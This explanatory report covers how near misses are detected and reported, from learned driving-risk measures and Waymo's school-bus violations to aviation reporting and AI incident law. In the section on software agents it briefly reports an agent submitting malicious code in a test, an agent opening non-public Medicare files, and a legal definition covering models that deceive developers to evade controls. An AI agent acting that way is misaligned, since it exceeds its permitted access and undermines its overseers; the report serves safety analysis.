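*Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) tests a second method from the same group, also trained without crash labels, on 2,591 crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving. The area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of alarms that are correct over all detection rates, was 0.900 for the learned measure and 0.818 for two-dimensional TTC. The median warning came 2.6 seconds ahead. This is better evidence for learned measures than the test on 66 near-crashes. A version of the work has since appeared in a journal as *Learning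 collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (2026).

Developers can use such measures to compare driving programs that have not crashed. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) scores a drive by how closely and for how long it approached unsafe states. The score agreed better with the collision labels in two test datasets than older measures did, and it revealed differences between four driving programs that their collision records did not show. At least one of these datasets, DeepAccident, is simulated, and the Leeds results are a reason for caution about simulated crashes.

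### Video and motion sensors

A fixed camera above a junction can supply the positions needed to calculate these measures. A program detects the road users in each frame, links the detections into tracks and converts them to positions on the ground. According to *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023), researchers usually collect a few hours to a few days of video and then estimate crash frequency with extreme value theory.

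Small position errors matter because the program calculates speed from the change in position between frames. If each position has an error of 0.3 m and the frames are a tenth of a second apart, the speed has an error of about 4 m/s, half the closing speed in the first TTC example. Comparing positions a full second apart reduces the error to 0.4 m/s, but the program then reacts late to sudden braking.

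A network can also learn to recognise near misses directly from dashcam footage, if it has examples. *Drive Video Analysis for the Detection of Traffic Near-Miss Incidents* (2018) reported that the well-known driving-image datasets, such as KITTI, contained no near misses.

The German project SimRa has a phone app that logs cyclists' location, motion and near misses during rides. *Enhancing Car-Following Models with Bike Dynamics for Improved Traffic Simulation* (2025) reports that the dataset contains more than 90,000 trips. *Cyclist Near-Miss Detection Using Lightweight Deep Temporal Neural Networks* (2025) trained a small network, XceptionCycle, to detect the near misses from the motion and location data alone. The network achieved an AUROC of 82% with less than half as many trainable parameters as the models it outperformed.

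XceptionCycle's Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.48. This coefficient measures how well a detector's yes-or-no decisions match the labels, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing. It depends on how common near misses are in the test. A detector that catches 74% of near misses and wrongly flags 26% of other riding scores 0.48 if half the test samples are near misses, but only about 0.11 if one in 100 is. In the second case, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be near misses. XceptionCycle could help researchers find places worth examining, but its results do not support treating each alarm as a near miss.

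Motion sensors can also be wrong because they register braking and swerving, so a pothole can look like a near miss. If a lorry passes 20 cm behind a cyclist and she never notices it, she rides on smoothly and the sensors don't record the near miss.

### Scarce and subjective labels

Every learned detector needs labels or some substitute for them. Crashes are rare. Near misses are more common, but identifying them takes more judgement. Drivers differ in the time to collision (TTC) they find critical, and a cyclist may report a close pass that the driver considered normal. For *AllTheDocks road safety dataset* (Chiang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), cyclists recorded rides across London and a separate group of London cyclists ranked the safety of each frame. Such labels measure how dangerous a scene looks to cyclists, which may differ from how often people crash there. A wide road with fast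 traffic and good visibility may look more dangerous than a quiet junction where a hedge hides the side road, even if more people crash at the junction.

*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) presents a method that learns from comparisons instead of absolute risk values. Deciding which of two situations is riskier is easier than giving either one a number. But the resulting ranking does not show whether the riskiest situation ends in a crash once in 100 times or once in a million.

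Some researchers avoid human labels by defining a near miss as a time-to-collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds and training a network to recognise those events. The network learns to reproduce the labels TTC gives, including those that are wrong. A high test score therefore shows only that the network can match the formula's output using different data.

### When the car misses what it nearly hit

Surrogate safety measures in an automated car usually depend on the perception system they are supposed to check, as does the safety-rule monitor by Lin and colleagues. If the perception system overlooks a pedestrian who jumps out of the way with half a second to spare, the near miss will not appear in the log.

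*Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a database of 34 million miles of driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan. It defines a cyclist event as beginning when the car's Mobileye sensor first detects the cyclist, so a cyclist the sensor never detects produces no event. The researchers also discarded events shorter than one second as noise or as too brief to matter. That rule would remove a cyclist detected only 0.8 seconds before the car passed, which could be the most dangerous kind of encounter.

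A log can also include an object but record its movement incorrectly. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system detected the woman in time but mispredicted her path. A TTC based on those predictions would not have indicated a collision until she was partly in the car's lane, about 1.5 seconds before impact.

This blind spot can make a worse system look better. Suppose one version of a car's software has 100 near misses in a year and fails to detect the other person in 10 of them, so the log contains 90. The next version has 120 and fails to detect the other person in 50, so the log contains 70. A developer who relies on the log will conclude that the update made the car safer. An extreme value model fitted to the same log would give the same wrong result, because the most important data are missing.

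Outside researchers work with a similarly selected set of events. In the SHRP2 test, Jiao and colleagues could use only 2,591 of 4,875 crashes and near-crashes, partly because the recording car's sensors may not have detected the other road user. The result of 0.900 therefore applies to dangers that the sensors registered.

Developers can recover some of the missed events by reprocessing the recordings after the drive. If a pedestrian becomes clearly visible in the third second, a program can trace her back through the earlier frames in which the car overlooked her. This doesn't work if she isn't detected in any frame. Roadside cameras are independent of the car, but as Anis, Li and colleagues note, vehicles hide one another from these cameras, and most streets have none. Often the only independent record is the memory of the person who jumped back, so the developer learns of the event only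 if that person reports it.

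## How near misses of AI systems are noticed, reported and overlooked

A near miss helps prevent harm only if a device or witness records the event and people then recognise it as a near miss, report it to those who can act on it, and correct the cause.

Suppose a driverless taxi passes 30 cm from a cyclist. If the car never detected the cyclist and nobody was filming, there is no record. If the pass is logged among thousands of ordinary ones, nobody looks at it. An engineer who does find it may tell only her own team, so the regulator and other companies with the same fault never hear of it. If the team then fixes the wrong problem, the close passes continue while everyone involved believes they have stopped.

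Near misses are harder to recognise when they are common. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that organisations often come to treat AI failures as normal before anyone recognises them as hazards, because the failures look so much like ordinary operation. People who use a system many times without trouble also come to rely on it more than they should, since severe failures are too rare to correct their trust in it. The paper offers this as a perspective and does not measure how often it happens.

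### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to stay stopped. In 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses in Austin and Atlanta and then drove past them.

The first step, recording, worked unusually well because the buses carried cameras. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), these include stop-arm cameras, which photograph vehicles that fail to stop. School Transportation News reports that Austin's school district fitted cameras to all 519 buses in 2024, before Waymo's cars became a problem. By late November 2025, the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What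 happens now?* (2025) reports six in Atlanta.

Both districts told Education Week (2026) that they had reported the violations to the police, who issued citations to the company. The Los Angeles district had no documented incidents, which could mean that there were none or that no camera caught them.

Waymo gave its account of the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. This software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, so the car drove on to clear the road.

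| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new software; most cars receive it in mid-September |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it; Waymo's own monitoring finds the event |
| October | Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in such events and identify the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an urgent software fix |
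| 5 to 17 November | The cars receive the fix |
| 2 December | Waymo decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

An anomaly detector would probably not have helped, because a school bus in daylight is a familiar sight and the car had already slowed for it. As in the Tempe crash, the system detected the object in time and then made a wrong prediction about it.

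Waymo found the fault within weeks and had fixed all its cars eight weeks after the first event in its chronology. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so it covered some 16 million miles in that time. Reporting was less successful. NHTSA's investigation began with a television report of a car that drove around a bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists no manufacturer reports. The Atlanta event also took place on 22 September, but neither document establishes whether it is the one Waymo's monitoring found. NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before, given the fleet's mileage.

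The Atlanta count supports that view but raises a doubt about the recall. The district says the first of its six cases was in May 2025, three months before Waymo released the software that the company blames. If that date is right, the first case had another cause.

Passing a stopped school bus with no child nearby was a violation rather than a near miss. At least one case was more serious. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes a letter from the Austin school district describing a car that passed "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", while the student was still in the road. Waymo replied in the recall report that no collision had occurred and that the cars' sensors, which detect pedestrians, had kept working. The cars might therefore have braked for a child who stepped out, but a car can have too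 little distance to stop when a child runs out from behind a bus.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for data that would separate the two kinds of event, including video from 30 seconds before each possible violation to 30 seconds after it. It also asked how Waymo first learned of each incident and how many times each car had met a stopped school bus. Without the number of encounters, nobody can tell whether 19 violations represent one encounter in ten or one in 10,000.

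### The wrong answer of 12 January 2026

The violations continued after the fix. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus from behind.

The waiting Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Novi, Michigan, who advises the cars. A fourth vehicle passed the bus before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hit. The NTSB is still investigating, and its account is preliminary.

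The car did what a monitor should do when it stopped, detected its own uncertainty and requested help, but the remote assistant's answer led it to pass the school bus illegally. If the car had waited until the stop arms went in, it would have obeyed the law. Adding a second safeguard does not always make a system safer, because the second can overrule the first when the first is right. A safer rule would let a remote assistant tell a car to stay where it is, but require more than one answer before the car passes a possible school bus.

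The NTSB has not yet explained the assistant's mistake. The video may have been unclear, or the assistant may have seen other vehicles driving past and assumed that the bus was not loading. These explanations call for different remedies, and neither has much to do with the fault that prompted Waymo's recall. On the bus's camera, however, the event looks just like those of the previous autumn. People usually recognise near misses by how they look from outside, so they can group together events whose causes engineers have to fix separately.

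### Whether the recall worked

The Austin district had doubted the fix from the start. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo had announced software updates. Some may have involved cars still waiting for the update. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools when children were arriving and leaving. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would do so. Waymo did not suspend its service, and said it believed its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers.

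By late January 2026 the count in Austin had risen to 23. The NTSB later began investigating another event, on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has solved the problem. It wrote that most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

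The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose Waymo's cars illegally passed 20 buses in the eight school weeks before the fix and 21 in the 35 or so school weeks after it. The weekly number would have fallen from 2.5 to 0.6. If the fleet drove more miles in the second period, the rate per encounter would have fallen even further. NHTSA's statement shows that the violations continued, but the agency has not published the numbers needed to work out how far the fix reduced them.

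Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. The company told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". A citation requires a camera or a witness, a school district that passes on the evidence, and a police force that acts on it. The first event in Waymo's chronology led to no citation. Schools were also on holiday for about a third of the period. The lack of citations is still some evidence of improvement, since the same cameras and police had produced at least 12 in the autumn of 2025.

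Human drivers also pass stopped buses. Only one of the six vehicles that did so on 12 January was Waymo's. School Bus Fleet (2026) reports that Austin has recorded thousands of such violations, the vast majority by people. There are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so these totals do not show which is more dangerous. Comparing them fairly requires the share of encounters in which each drives past the bus, and calculating that again requires the number of encounters.

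Waymo also claims 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers have in the same cities, and NPR cites two independent analyses that support its general claim to be safer. But encounters with school buses that are loading children make up a tiny part of all driving, so a car could be dangerous in that situation and still have an excellent overall crash record.

There is good reason to treat software violations differently from human ones, even when they occur at the same rate. If a driver illegally passes a bus because she was looking at her phone, that reveals little about how other drivers will behave. But when a Waymo car does it, thousands of other cars may have the same fault, so recognising one event can lead to a fix for all of them.

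### Confidential reports and the collision near Washington

Aviation has collected reports of near misses for much longer than the AI field has. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares a report. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, normally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Pilots therefore have a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) adds that international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated, and that the aim is not to assign blame.

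Good reporting did not prevent the collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington's National Airport on 29 January 2025, which killed all 67 people on the two aircraft. In March 2025 the NTSB published a count of close approaches between airliners and helicopters there from October 2021 to December 2024.

| Separation | Close approaches |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 |
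| Less than 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 |

The close approaches in the first row are hard to use as a warning because they amounted to 1.6% of the 944,179 airline flights in that period, and many were probably routine and legal. The second row averages about two events a month, few enough for one analyst to examine each. The map also showed the cause, which was that a helicopter at the highest altitude its route allowed could pass about 75 feet below an airliner approaching one of the runways. The FAA restricted helicopter flights near the airport only after the collision.

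The airport had records and reports, but nobody with the power to move the route acted on them. Anyone who proposes copying aviation's reporting system for AI should therefore also decide who must read the reports and after how many similar events that person must respond.

### Software agents

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, can also have near misses. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported a test in which an agent submitted malicious code to a software project. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected it. Whether such a case is a near miss depends on how many checks were left, as with the pharmacist who stopped a wrong dose. If the project were fully simulated, nobody could have been harmed, and the same event would count as a test result rather than a near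 miss.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. This was an incident even if the agent did nothing with the files and no patient was harmed, because a breach had taken place. It would have been a near miss if an access control had stopped the agent from opening the files.

OpenAI learned of the breach only in August, about two months later. Recognition is probably the weakest of the four steps for agents. A child nearly hit by a car usually notices, as do bystanders, but an agent may open a file with no witness, and the access looks much like the millions of legitimate ones in a server's log.

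Companies search such logs automatically. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes systems that screen inputs and outputs as they occur, followed by slower checks on stored records. It also cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study could count only incidents that were detected. The share that goes undetected is unknown, and it is probably higher for near misses because they cause no damage for anyone to complain about.

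### What the law requires companies to report

The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents". Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Act defines these mainly by actual harm and leaves out near misses. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident.

Gomez and colleagues see a partial exception, because a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights also counts as a serious incident, even without physical harm. An agent that opened private medical files in Europe might qualify. But Gomez and colleagues add that nobody has translated these duties into signs a developer could look for in its data, so companies cannot easily tell when they have to report.

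The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) puts the Act's duties into practice for companies that sign it. Signatories agree to identify and reduce large-scale risks, such as loss of control over a model, and to report incidents. The European Commission's reporting template for these models is also for serious incidents, so a near miss does not by itself trigger a report.

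California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, goes slightly further. Its "critical safety incidents" include cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. By contrast, the theft of a model's internal settings counts only if it leads to death or injury, which the developer may never find out about. New York has adopted the same definition. The Medicare breach would probably fall outside it, unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that met the conditions for deception.

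A standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated cars in the United States. Two Waymo cases show how much reporting depends on physical contact. In one, on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later. In the other, a Waymo car passed a bus in Austin while a student was still in the road. The car made no contact with the student, so there was no crash to report. NHTSA's questions to Waymo include a separate category for incidents that the order does not cover.

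The order has also become less strict. In School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026), critics warn that looser crash reporting could hide trends, while the US Transportation Secretary defends the change.

Regulators can still act on near misses they hear about in other ways. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into active construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and filed a recall, although it knew of no collisions or injuries from cars in closed lanes. Such action depends on the regulator finding out, which for school buses required a television station and a school district with cameras.

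### The case for near-miss surveillance

In July 2026 Sidhu and colleagues reported that no widely adopted system of near-miss surveillance exists for AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely use such surveillance to detect danger. Individual companies such as Waymo do monitor for near misses, but they have no shared system for telling one another what they find.

Public databases fill little of the gap. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer collection, accepts events that nearly caused harm, but it depends mainly on news reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 75 incidents with automated vehicles in the database from July 2014 to February 2025. More than half of the months had none, and the average delay before a report was 170 days. Waymo filed a recall 79 days after the first event in its chronology, so a warning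 with the average delay would have arrived three months after the filing.

The main argument for collecting near misses is that they reveal faults that can be corrected before anyone is hurt. In the school-bus case, for example, two districts had documented 25 violations by November 2025, no child was injured, and the company changed its software. The benefit would be greater if other makers of automated cars learned of the cause, since they too may have designed their cars not to block buses. Another argument is that some events look trivial one at a time but become serious in large numbers.

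Sidhu and colleagues cite researchers at Georgetown University who want companies to report all incidents and near misses. Gomez and colleagues propose a narrower rule, which is to alert other countries to a near miss only if it reveals a kind of failure that could affect other systems or countries. This would exclude a car that brakes late because of a damaged sensor, but include a fault in software that many companies use.

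Gomez and colleagues tested this rule and seven others on ten cases. The rule caught an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. The exposure had done limited damage but could have done much more. However, the eight rules together excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which Gomez and colleagues label a near miss. They wrote the rules and judged the cases themselves, so an independent test might find more gaps.

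### Cost, over-reporting and liability

The work of reviewing near misses depends heavily on how they are defined. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and has one reportable near miss every 10,000 miles, which makes 200 a week, or 10,400 a year. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 5,200 hours a year, the work of about three people. A company of Waymo's size could afford this. If the definition covered ten times as many events, the company would need about 30 reviewers, and the regulator would receive 104,000 reports a year from that company alone. Serious cases would then be easy to overlook, as they were among the 15,214 close approaches near Washington.

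Companies could reduce the number of reports by grouping events that share a cause. Gomez and colleagues include such a rule, modelled on EU requirements for banks. Waymo would file one report about school buses instead of 25, stating the number of violations and encounters. But someone has to establish the cause first. Grouping events by appearance would have put the remote assistant's wrong answer of 12 January with the software fault of the previous autumn, and the assistant's mistake might have gone unnoticed.

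Reporting can also make a careful company look worse, because a company that overlooks more of its near misses has fewer to report. Abraham and colleagues point out that the number of reports depends on how often harm occurs per mile or per use, how much people use the system, and how readily they notice and report problems. Publishing the mileage alongside the reports corrects for use, but not for how readily people notice and report problems. A regulator also needs an independent record to compare with the company's, such as the video from the school buses.

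The objection about liability is the hardest to answer. A company that labels an event a near miss creates evidence that it knew of a danger, which a lawyer can use after a later crash. Its managers may therefore prefer not to investigate such events closely. Aviation protects people who report, but that protection suits a pilot better than a company. A pilot may be the only person who knows about her mistake, whereas a car's log exists whether or not the company volunteers it. NHTSA can demand such records and fine a company up to $27,874 per violation per day for refusing. If regulators promised companies immunity in return for data they can already demand, the public would give up a lot for little benefit.

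Confidential reporting makes more sense for the people who work with these systems. No log would show why the assistant in Michigan answered "No", or whether colleagues had made the same mistake when no camera was nearby. Remote assistants, safety drivers and engineers know these things, but like pilots, they may not report them if they expect to lose their jobs.
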